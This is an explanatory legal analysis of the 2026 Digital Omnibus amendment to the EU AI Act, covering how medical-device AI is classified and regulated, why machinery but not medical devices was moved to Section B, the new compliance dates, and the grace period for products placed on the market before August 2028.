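# The May 2026 AI Act Omnibus deal and its effect on medical and life-sciences AI in the EU

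## What rules did medical AI in the EU already face before the deal?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. On 7 May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and for the Council, where the member states' governments sit, agreed to amend it. Their deal became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI or the Omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Omnibus delayed the Act's main duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to August 2028. It released makers of machinery, but not makers of medical AI, from having to satisfy both the AI Act and their own product law. The European Commission, in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), presented the deal as making the Act easier for businesses to implement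 while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. How much the deal helps a medical software company depends on what the company already had to do. Most of those duties come from device law, which is older than the AI Act and does not treat AI as a special case.

### Medical device law

Two regulations from 2017 govern medical AI in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), covers devices from bandages to pacemakers. *Regulation (EU) 2017/746*, the IVDR, covers in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood or tissue. A program that reads X-rays falls under the MDR, while one that interprets blood test results would normally fall under the IVDR. The two laws work in much the same way, but the IVDR has its own risk classes, from A to D.

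Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software on its own is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as the diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment of disease. The MDR defines this "intended purpose" by the manufacturer's own statements in the label, instructions for use, sales material and clinical evaluation. A spreadsheet does not become a device because a hospital uses it, and lifestyle and well-being apps are not covered. Two companies could sell the same neural network, one as a general image-analysis tool and the other as a medical device, and only the second would need to comply. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide to the official guidance on medical software, also says that how the rules apply depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, not on how it works.

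That guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member-state representatives that the Commission chairs. Its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) is the common reference for deciding whether a program is a device and how risky it is, though it is not legally binding and is not a Commission document.

The MDR has four risk classes, from lowest to highest: I, IIa, IIb and III. An annex sets out 22 classification rules, and if several apply to the same product, the strictest one determines its class. Rule 11, written for software, bases the class on the decision that the software's output informs and the worst outcome that could follow from that decision.

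| Class | Software that Rule 11 puts there | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | All software outside the cases below | The manufacturer, as a rule |
| IIa | Software that supplies information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment, or that monitors physiological processes | A notified body |
| IIb | The same, where a decision could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, or where a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger | A notified body |
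| III | The same, where a decision could lead to death or irreversible deterioration | A notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products against the law, a procedure that goes by the name of conformity assessment. Most diagnostic software exists to inform a diagnostic decision, so Rule 11 leaves little of it in Class I, where the manufacturer can vouch for its own product. The rule also takes no interest in technique. A hand-written formula and a deep neural network with the same intended purpose land in the same class. (The European Commission (2025) has proposed changing Rule 11 as part of a wider reform of device law, which Parliament and Council are still considering.)

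### From design to market under the MDR alone

Suppose a company of 60 people has built software that flags suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays. The example is invented, but any manufacturer of such software has to take the same steps.

It starts with the intended purpose, which already leaves the class open to argument. A missed lung cancer can kill, so a strict reading of Rule 11 suggests Class III. According to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs specialists, the official guidance puts one cancer diagnosis program in that class. This example assumes Class IIb because a radiologist reads every image whether or not the software flags it, so the software adds a second look and never clears a patient by itself. A notified body might not accept this reasoning. The class matters a good deal to the company because Class III devices, with some exceptions, automatically require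 a clinical investigation (a study of the device on human subjects), while Class IIb software does not.

While the engineers train the model, the company has to set up the quality management system that the MDR requires. This is a set of written procedures covering the whole organisation, from design and the choice of suppliers to the handling of faults. As part of this system, the company runs a risk management process. For this product, the obvious hazards are missed tumours and false alarms that send healthy people for further scans. The company also compiles technical documentation detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the device complies with the law.

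The company must also carry out a clinical evaluation, in which it gathers and assesses clinical data to show that the software is safe, performs as claimed and benefits patients. The law sets no fixed number of patients or minimum accuracy. The company must specify how much evidence is enough and justify that amount. It can use both data from its own investigations and published data on another product, if it demonstrates that the two products are equivalent.

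Once the file is ready, the company applies to a notified body. It may choose any body authorised for this type of device, but it may not apply to two at once. On the usual route for Class IIb, the notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation of at least one representative device from each group of similar devices. A company with a single product can expect a full examination of that product's file, including the clinical evaluation. The MDR also allows a route that suits factory-made goods better than software, in which the notified body examines a specimen of the device and the manufacturer then verifies that what it makes conforms to that type.

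If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to five years. It can attach conditions, such as limiting the intended purpose to certain groups of patients or requiring follow-up studies. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the device and applies the CE marking, which shows that the device meets the applicable EU rules and allows the company to sell it in every member state.

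Supervision continues after the software is sold. The notified body audits the company at least once a year and also makes unannounced visits. The company must collect data on how the software performs in use and update a safety report at least annually. It has 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, 10 if someone has died or has suffered an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. Under the MDR, an "incident" includes a deterioration in a device's performance as well as a malfunction. If a hospital replaces its X-ray equipment and machine-learning software starts to miss tumours on the new images, the company may well have a serious incident to report, even though the code has not changed. The company must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious problems if that rise could upset the balance of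 benefit and risk.

The company must also submit its plans to the notified body before it alters the approved design or widens its claims for the device. The notified body assesses how significant the change is and whether the device still meets the requirements. This is one of the more awkward parts of the MDR for a company that wants to retrain its model every few months.

### Two routes into the AI Act's high-risk category

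The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), applies across sectors. It bans a few practices and imposes transparency duties on some systems, but most of its requirements apply only to "high-risk" AI. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

One way for an AI system to be high-risk, under Article 6(1), has two conditions. The system must be a product under one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product (roughly, a part that protects people or property or whose failure would endanger them). The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment before sale. The X-ray software meets both conditions, since it is a medical device and its class requires assessment by a notified body. It would also meet them in Class IIa or Class III, so the doubt about its class makes no difference here. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide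 to the official guidance on how the AI Act and device law fit together, concludes more generally that most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk.

A device's class under the MDR helps determine its status under the AI Act, but high-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher MDR class or by itself require a notified body. Class I software that the manufacturer certifies itself generally does not become high-risk by this route, however sophisticated its AI. Rule 11, which lawmakers wrote seven years before the AI Act, therefore strongly influences which medical software the AI Act treats as high-risk.

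The other route to high-risk status, under Article 6(2), is based on a list of sensitive uses in Annex III. The list includes the triage of emergency patients, decisions on who is eligible for public healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A listed use is enough to make a system high-risk, even if no product law or notified body is involved, unless the company can show that its particular system poses no significant risk of harm. A system can also qualify by both routes, and the European Union clarified in the Omnibus that the company must then follow the assessment procedure in the product law.

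The Act divides responsibility between "providers", who develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, and "deployers", who use it professionally. Hogan Lovells' *MDCG published new guidance on the interplay between the MDR & IVDR* explains that the MDCG reads the MDR's "manufacturer" as the AI Act's "provider", so the X-ray company is both. The AI Act's "deployer" differs from the MDR's "user", as the trade publisher GMP Publishing also notes from the guidance. The user is the person who operates the device, in this case the radiologist, while the deployer is the hospital under whose authority the radiologist works. The hospital has its own duties under the AI Act.

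The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, and build automatic logging into it. The provider must also give deployers adequate information, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A quality management system must cover all of these duties.

### Section A and Section B

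Annex I of the AI Act splits the EU's product laws into two lists. Whether those requirements apply to a company directly through the AI Act depends on which list includes the law covering its product.

The AI Act applies alongside the laws listed in Section A, which include the MDR and IVDR as well as laws on toys, lifts and radio equipment. The X-ray company must therefore satisfy the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly, in addition to the MDR's requirements. Under Article 43, it goes through a single approval procedure, the MDR's conformity assessment, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. The same notified body checks the product against both laws, so it needs the competence to assess both.

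For AI in products under Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft, only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. Manufacturers are supposed to become subject to the high-risk requirements once the EU has written equivalent requirements into the sector's own rules. In civil aviation, for instance, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. An aircraft manufacturer would then find its AI requirements in aviation law and deal with the aviation authorities it already knows.

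Section B does not exempt products from the substance of the AI Act, at least on paper, but it changes who writes the detailed rules, where companies find them and which authorities apply them. Unlike Section A, it also carries the risk that manufacturers will have little to comply with until someone writes the sector's rules. In autumn 2025, machinery was still in Section A, alongside medical devices.

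By then the authorities had explained how the two sets of rules should work together for medical AI. On 19 June 2025 the European Commission published *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers that the MDCG had adopted jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board, the body in which member states coordinate on the AI Act. Al-Faruque (2025), in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act*, reported that it covered risk, conformity assessment and changes that a manufacturer plans in advance, the last of which is relevant to the retraining problem. NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a summary by the testing and certification organisation, says that high-risk medical AI must comply with both device law and the AI Act, though manufacturers could add the new duties to their existing processes.

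Under the AI Act, high-risk duties would start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The X-ray company, planning its launch in autumn 2025, needed an MDR certificate to sell its software. From August 2027, AI devices that required a notified body would also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

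## Why did machinery get an exemption when medical devices did not?

The exemption for machinery was a compromise. In spring 2026 the European Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B, including the MDR and IVDR, while the Council wanted to move none. They agreed to move only the one on machinery. The Omnibus's stated reason for choosing machinery would apply almost as well to medical devices, so the negotiation must explain most of the choice.

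### Three positions

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies would rely on were late. Duties for AI in regulated products would start twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available. MedTech Europe (2026), the trade association of device and diagnostics makers, gave the latest possible date as 2 August 2028. The Commission did not propose changing either list of product laws, because it wanted the AI Act to remain "horizontal", a single set of requirements across sectors.

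Less than a month later, on 16 December, the Commission took a different line on medical devices, proposing a separate revision of the MDR and IVDR that would move both laws to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a February position paper from the digital industry's trade association, argued that the Commission had in effect accepted industry's case and should treat comparable sectors the same way. At the start of 2026, medical devices therefore seemed more likely than machinery to leave Section A.

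The Council adopted its position on 13 March. It replaced the Commission's movable dates with fixed ones and kept the AI Act and product law applying in parallel. It responded to complaints about overlap with guidance. In the Council of the European Union's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026), the Cypriot Presidency, which chaired Council meetings at the time, described a new recital on how the two sets of rules fit together and a new duty for the Commission to explain how companies could comply with the least burden.

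Governments were in a hurry because the first high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026. In the written comments in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark wanted a targeted extension of deadlines to remain the main aim, Finland opposed additions that could complicate and delay the law, and Ireland asked for fixed dates. None of the three mentioned medical devices in these general remarks, but redrawing Annex I would have been hard to reconcile with what they wanted.

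Parliament wanted the AI requirements for medical devices, such as X-ray software, to be in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), though those requirements still had to be written. It adopted this negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to the legal news site Conventus Law.

| | AI in medical devices | AI in machinery | Start of high-risk duties for AI in products |
|---|---|---|---|
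| Commission, November 2025 | AI Act applies directly | AI Act applies directly | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Council, March 2026 | AI Act applies directly, with guidance | AI Act applies directly, with guidance | 2 August 2028 |
| Parliament, March 2026 | Requirements move into device law | Requirements move into machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Omnibus, July 2026 | AI Act applies directly, but the Commission can limit it where device law protects people equally well | Requirements move into machinery law | 2 August 2028 |

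### Who pressed for what

On the day of the vote, *Industry calls on European Parliament to intervene on AI Act* (O'Shea, 2026) reported that almost 50 digital industry organisations had asked for the same transfer as Parliament. They cited a Commission analysis in which a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year after that. Other estimates put the initial cost at €600,000, including certification and staff. But these are the full costs of meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and a move to Section B would presumably save only part of them, since the same requirements are supposed to reappear in sector law.

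The medical device industry also lobbied for an exemption. MedTech Europe, in *AI Act deal lands* (2026), says it approached Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors together with DIGITALEUROPE and COCIR, another health technology association. The three associations argued that the MDR and IVDR already set strict requirements for safety and performance, and that a second layer of rules would add paperwork and slow patients' access to new products without making those products safer.

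DIGITALEUROPE (2026) published a question-and-answer paper on 31 March to rebut the opponents' arguments. The most concrete of these came from TÜV AI.Lab, a venture of Germany's technical inspection companies, which had found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A contained no AI-specific requirements. On this view, moving those laws to Section B would in practice exempt the products they cover. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, took up the argument. Both organisations speak for businesses that sell conformity assessments, so neither is neutral. Still, the finding holds for the MDR, which does not treat AI separately from other software, so a detailed rule on training data, for example, would have to come from somewhere else.

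Privacy and civil rights groups objected to the Omnibus more broadly, seeing it as a rollback of protections presented as simplification (The Next Web, 2026). DIGITALEUROPE also tried to answer the objection that most member states were neutral or opposed to the transfer, but the critics turned out to be right on that point.

MedTech Europe credits "sustained pressure from Germany" for machinery's exemption. It was explaining its own defeat, and the Council papers do not identify which governments asked for the exemption. But BVMed, the German medical technology association, had described a similar pattern before the deal. Its March position paper, *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), welcomed calls from member states to clarify how the AI Act and sector law interact, and noted that those calls concerned industrial AI. On medical devices, it pointed to the Commission's proposed revision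 of the MDR and to Parliament's amendments. The medical sector therefore had support in the Commission and Parliament, but there was little sign of support in the Council, which was the institution resisting.

### The talks fail over Annex I

Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate EU laws in closed meetings called trilogues. They held the first one on the Omnibus on 26 March, and by 17 April their staff had settled most of the text. That day the Presidency asked the member states' ambassadors what it could agree to on the rest. Its note, the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), was restricted but leaked.

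Three weeks before the deal, the Presidency wrote that there was "no support in the Council" for moving all the sector laws. It expected the move to leave those sectors largely exempt from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future", and it feared inconsistent supervision and less legal certainty. It gave medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery as examples, so its objection applied to machinery as much as to medical devices.

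It offered Parliament a package instead:

- a way to limit AI Act requirements where a sector law already gives equal or better protection
- a deadline for the Commission's guidance on combining procedures
- a narrower definition of "safety component", so that fewer systems would count as high-risk
- a clarification that risk management need not cover risks that the AI system does not affect
- a clarification that manufacturers keep their choice of conformity assessment procedure

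The note also listed four options for the ambassadors in case this was not enough. Option A was the package alone. Option B added work on standards to bridge the AI Act and sector law, and option C added a clarification of which risks count when a system is classified, particularly for machinery and radio equipment. Option D combined the package and that clarification with a transfer of some sector laws to Section B, "for example the Machinery Regulation". The Presidency had thus named machinery, but not medical devices, as a possible concession eleven days before the next trilogue.

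That trilogue began in Strasbourg on 28 April and broke down around two in the morning. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who blamed the collapse on Parliament's push to move laws from Section A to Section B. The negotiators had already agreed on the new dates. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) also cites a dispute over the details of a ban on apps that create fake nude images, and reports that Parliament blamed the Council for refusing to compromise.

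IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that the Commission did not support Parliament's exemptions either. This is a little surprising, since the Commission had proposed the move for medical devices in December. Perhaps it objected to moving every sector at once, or wanted to deal with devices in the separate reform.

### The deal of 6 to 7 May

The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached an agreement during the night that moved machinery to Section B. They had also considered moving medical devices and toys, according to the law firm Linklaters in *Omnibus agreement*. The German occupational safety body KAN says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious, which fits a late concession better than a planned reform.

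In April, the Council Presidency proposed letting the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where sector law offered equivalent protection. Sectors that stayed in Section A got a stronger version of that offer. The final text covers more of the Act's obligations and requires the Commission to adopt the necessary rules by 2 August 2027. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls the overall result "targeted, not horizontal".

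Machinery makers will eventually have to meet AI requirements. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act.

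Trade unionists doubt that this will protect workers. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why. They argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee, and that safeguards will remain unsettled until August 2028. However, the AI Act's duties for other products now start on the same date. The exemption therefore adds delay only if the Commission is late, in which case machinery will have a gap in its AI rules that medical devices will not.

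Member states' ambassadors confirmed the agreement on 13 May (Council of the European Union, *Letter sent to the European Parliament*, 2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

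### Does the official reason also fit medical devices?

EU legislators explain the machinery exemption in recital 42 of the Omnibus, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for a law. They write that AI can make machines more efficient and foster innovation, and that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. They consider it appropriate to regulate AI in machinery through the sector's own law because of the "specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector" and the need to simplify.

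Most of this reasoning would apply equally to medical devices. AI is useful there too, and the risk of overlap is at least as plausible. Both the MDR and the AI Act, for instance, have rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Legislators could also have ordered the Commission to add AI requirements to the MDR by August 2028, as they did for machinery. The only stated reason that distinguishes machinery is its "specific nature", which the recital does not explain. Recital 37 makes the exemption harder to understand, because in it the same legislators describe the AI Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, which would leave little need for an exemption in any sector.

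A better argument, which they did not use, is that the 2023 Machinery Regulation already has some rules for safety components that use machine learning, while the 2017 MDR offers less to build on. The Machinery Regulation is therefore probably the exception in TÜV AI.Lab's count. This difference might justify moving machinery first, but it would not show that medical devices should stay in Section A permanently.

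The other possible explanation is that the EU was already reforming device law. Neither the Presidency's note of 17 April nor recital 42 gives this as a reason. The clearest link between the two files came after the deal, in a Commission statement published with the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026). The statement called the agreement "coherent" with the Commission's proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR, and said that the agreement did not affect that proposal. The separate reform probably made it easier to leave medical devices out of the exemption, because their supporters could seek changes through that reform instead. On the day of the deal, MedTech Europe called on legislators to use the revision to bring the AI requirements into device law.

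## When do the rules now apply, and what happens to products already on sale?

Medical devices remain under the AI Act. For AI in devices that need a notified body, the Act's high-risk requirements now start on 2 August 2028. If a device is already on sale by then, its maker can keep selling it, including new copies, without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This condition may matter more than the date for companies that regularly retrain their software.

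### The new dates

Article 113 of the AI Act contains the timetable. The Omnibus changed it as follows for high-risk systems:

| Route into the high-risk category | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Article 6(2), Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Regulated products, including medical devices (Article 6(1), Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

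The Commission has no power to change these dates, as Linklaters points out, so any further delay would take another law.

Article 6(1), the rule that makes medical devices high-risk, was originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, according to the MDCG's questions and answers of June 2025 (the 2025 FAQ). Some accounts use an earlier date and so overstate the delay. *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, says AI under the MDR and IVDR was "set to face stringent requirements from August 2026", which would make the delay two years. August 2026 was the original date for the uses in Annex III, and most of the Act's other rules did start then.

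The mistake is easy to make because recital 40 of the Omnibus calls 2 August 2026 the "initial date of application" of the high-risk obligations in general, and mentions only two sentences later that the original dates differed.

Authorities and notified bodies also have deadlines before August 2028. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law by 1 August 2027. Its rules limiting some AI Act requirements are due by 2 August 2027, and every member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new AI, by the same date. Guidance on monitoring products after sale is due by 2 September 2027. Notified bodies that already work under device law have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. If the Commission publishes its guidelines on product law on time, the X-ray company will have them a year before its duties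 start.

### Duties that did not move

The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, as the law firm's alert White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) stresses, and not even all of that chapter. Several other sets of rules already apply to medical AI:

- The MDR and IVDR apply in full, so the X-ray company's duties under device law are unchanged.
- Data protection law covers the patient data that companies use to train and run their systems. The Omnibus also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Legislators wanted companies to be able to use this permission while they prepare for the high-risk rules.
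- The Act's original bans, for instance on certain manipulative systems, have applied since 2 February 2025. Bans on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, followed on 2 December 2026. Recital 12 leaves room for medicine: it allows anatomical simulations and mammograms with the patient's consent, and diagnosis and treatment in exceptional cases where the patient cannot give it.
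- Providers and deployers have had a duty on AI literacy since February 2025. They originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since the Omnibus, they have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.
- Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have had their own duties since 2 August 2025. Models that were already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027.
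- The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Systems already on the market on that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

According to the 2025 FAQ, the bans and transparency duties apply regardless of a device's class. A symptom-checking chatbot therefore has to make clear to patients that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, even if no notified body reviews it. The X-ray software sends its flag to a radiologist, so the company probably has little to do under Article 50. If the company added a feature that drafted the radiologist's report, the software would be generating text, and the company would have to check whether the marking rule applied.

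Some duties outside Chapter III apply only to high-risk systems, such as the AI Act's own rules on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Their formal start dates did not change either. But legislators delayed the part of Chapter III that contains Article 6, the rule for classifying systems as high-risk. Until August 2028, no medical device is high-risk under Article 6(1), so these duties do not apply to medical devices through that route. The 2025 FAQ used the same reasoning about the original dates.

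### One sale before the deadline

Under Article 111(2), if a company placed a high-risk system on the market before the start date, the AI Act applies to the system's operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The Act's bans apply regardless. Operators include deployers, so a hospital that uses such a system is also exempt from the high-risk duties for it. The Omnibus calls this a grace period, although for most products it has no end date.

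Before the Omnibus, this rule looked much less generous. In EU product law, "placing on the market" normally refers to each individual product, not a type of product, and the 2025 FAQ applied that meaning to medical AI. Each copy a company sold after the start date would have had to comply, even if it was identical to earlier copies. Hospitals that already had the X-ray software could have kept using it, but the company could not have signed up a new hospital without meeting the AI Act's requirements.

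Legislators took the opposite view in recital 39 of the Omnibus. The rule now works in this order:

1. The company lawfully sells at least one unit in the EU, or puts one into service there, before the start date.
2. It may then go on selling other units of the same type and model after that date, with no additional duties or certificates, as long as the design stays the same.
3. If it changes the design significantly after the start date, it must meet all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the conformity assessment.

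Recital 39 is probably worth more than the extra year to a company with a certified product, because it could remove the cost of compliance for as long as the product is sold, while the delay only postpones it.

This protection is not certain, because the words "type and model" appear only in the recital. Article 111(2) refers to systems that "have been placed on the market". EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override the article it explains. The two are compatible here, so the company would have a good argument.

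The first unit must also be sold lawfully, so the X-ray company would need its MDR certificate and CE marking before the sale. Supplying the software to a hospital for a clinical investigation would not count, because under the MDR, supplying an investigational device is not placing it on the market. A sale in the United States would not count either.

The Omnibus also fixed a drafting problem in Article 111(2), which had set 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for every high-risk system, a year before medical devices could be classed as high-risk. The 2025 FAQ applied the 2027 date to them "by analogy". Article 111(2) now refers to the start date in Article 113. Article 113 contains two dates, but the natural reading is that each system's cut-off is the date on which the rules start to apply to it. On that reading, the cut-off for medical devices is 2 August 2028, and the 2025 FAQ is out of date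 on both the deadline and the treatment of later copies.

### The X-ray software in 2028

Suppose the X-ray company receives its MDR certificate in early 2028 and makes its first sale of the software to a private hospital in March, about five months before the high-risk rules apply. In September, a second private hospital buys the same version. The company has no obligations under the high-risk rules for either sale.

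Also in September, the company fixes a bug that made the program crash when it opened files from one brand of X-ray machine. The model and its results stay the same, so the fix should not count as a significant change in design. The closest official guidance is the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the guide allows companies to treat software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance with the law.

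In October the company finishes retraining the model on 200,000 new images, and the new version finds more small tumours but also raises more false alarms. If this is a significant change in design, the company must bring the new version into full compliance with the AI Act before releasing it. The company would need data governance, logging and documentation, which its notified body would have to assess. Meanwhile, the company could presumably keep selling the March version, since that version's design has not changed.

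If the company had delivered the retrained version to a customer in July, the AI Act would not have prevented this. Under the 2025 FAQ's reasoning, only changes made on or after the start date count. The company would still have had to take the change through the MDR's procedure, so in practice it would have needed to finish the retraining well before the summer.

In November a public hospital buys the March version. The sale is not a problem, but Article 111(2) requires providers and deployers of systems "intended to be used by public authorities" to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The Omnibus did not change this date, so for medical devices the time between the start of the duties and this deadline has shrunk from three years to two.

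The AI Act does not define "public authority", so whether the term covers a public hospital is open to argument. The Act's rules on assessing effects on fundamental rights use a broader term, "bodies governed by public law", so a company could argue that a hospital provides care rather than exercising authority. Relying on that argument would be unwise in a country where public bodies run most of the hospitals. Having a private first customer does not help either, because the test is whom the system is intended for. Since a company of 60 people is unlikely to maintain separate versions for public and private customers, the grace period would probably end in 2030 for all its customers.

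### How much change is too much?

The retrained model raises three separate legal questions.

| Legal test | What the company has to ask | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Significant change in design (AI Act, Article 111(2)) | Has a product from before the start date changed enough to lose its grace period? | All high-risk duties apply |
| Substantial modification (AI Act, Article 3(23)) | Does a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee affect compliance or alter the intended purpose? | The system needs a new conformity assessment |
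| Change to an approved device (MDR, Annex IX) | Could the change affect safety, performance or the conditions of use? | The notified body must approve it first |

The AI Act has its own concept of "substantial modification", and the 2025 FAQ did not guarantee that it would match the MDR's test. OpenRegulatory's guide to the FAQ advises companies to carry out the two tests separately. Retraining a model could require a notified body's approval under the MDR without being a substantial modification under the AI Act.

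The AI Act's own two tests, "significant change" and "substantial modification", are closer to each other, and recital 177 of the original Act describes them as equivalent in substance. This is of limited help for a product in its grace period, because a substantial modification is defined relative to the system's first conformity assessment and by whether the change affects compliance with the AI Act's requirements. Such a product has never had to comply with those requirements, and no one has assessed it against them. The company and its notified body would presumably have to use the MDR assessment as a substitute.

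Under Article 43(4), a provider can describe future changes to a learning system in advance and have them checked during the first conformity assessment. Those changes are then not substantial modifications when the provider makes them, and according to the 2025 FAQ, they should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. The X-ray company could therefore satisfy both laws with one approved plan, such as to retrain twice a year on images from the same types of machine and release a new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one in any group of patients.

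A company relying on the grace period has not gone through an AI Act assessment, where such a plan would be approved. It might argue that a plan accepted under the MDR should have the same effect, but Article 111(2) does not provide for this. It is slightly perverse that a company that complies with the AI Act from the start can retrain within agreed limits, while one that relies on the grace period has to judge each time whether retraining has changed the product enough to bring it under the Act.

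### Is a retrained model still the same system?

No official guidance yet explains when retraining counts as a substantial modification. In June 2026, according to Schnurr, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such modifications. The 2025 FAQ says someone will then have to work out how they apply to medical devices.

Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft. The paper treats routine retraining as a grey area. One of its examples is a hiring tool that a company retrains periodically on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the tool's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. Similarly, retraining might make the X-ray software better at finding tumours in men and worse at finding them in women, even if its overall accuracy stayed the same. Schnurr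 counts a change in accuracy across groups among the changes that could affect compliance.

Schnurr suggests that the guidelines include general criteria, a classification of technical changes, and lists of examples that do and do not count as significant changes. Device law offers a model for such guidelines. When the MDR replaced older directives, devices with certificates under the old rules could stay on sale for a time if their design and intended purpose did not change significantly. The MDCG published a flowchart and examples, including some for software, to help companies decide whether a change was significant. Device makers are therefore used to this kind of question, although the MDCG did not write its guidance with the AI Act's requirements in mind.

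In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) applies an old philosophical question to the AI Act: how much can a thing change before it becomes a different thing? In Ferrario's account, an AI system remains the same as long as there is no change in what it is designed to do, the standards it has to meet (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), or how well it meets them.

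Ferrario's main medical example is a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains it on new data through a series of overnight updates. The provider also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups and a new type of explanation. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario agrees with the clinicians, unless the provider had set out these changes in advance, because the additions alter the standards the system has to meet.

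Read literally, this strict criterion would count a system as new even if its accuracy had clearly improved, and few companies would want regulators to adopt it. Ferrario offers it as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a tested compliance procedure. It does suggest that the X-ray company would benefit from recording exactly how the March version performs, including in each group of patients. Without that record, the company will struggle to show in October that little has changed.

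Ferrario also argues that the AI Act lacks a criterion for deciding when two systems in use at the same time are the same. Recital 39 makes this gap more important, because the grace period now covers later copies of the "same type and model". Suppose the second hospital wants fewer false alarms, so the company sets a higher threshold for flagging an image there. The code is identical, but the software will miss more tumours in the second hospital than in the first. It is not obvious whether the two hospitals have the same model, particularly if the company did not offer this setting before August 2028.

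A system can also behave differently without any change to its design. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and a second uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under a plan approved in advance. The second system then receives scores unlike those it was tested on, and its alarms may become less reliable. If the second system were in its grace period, it would still be covered, because its own design hasn't changed.

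### The incentive to sell early and change little

A company with an almost finished product has a reason to sell one copy before 2 August 2028 and avoid major changes afterwards. It is too early to tell how many will do so. The MDR makes this harder to time, because the company needs a certificate before the first sale and does not control how quickly its notified body works. Some hospitals may also insist that the products they buy comply with the AI Act, even when the law does not require it.

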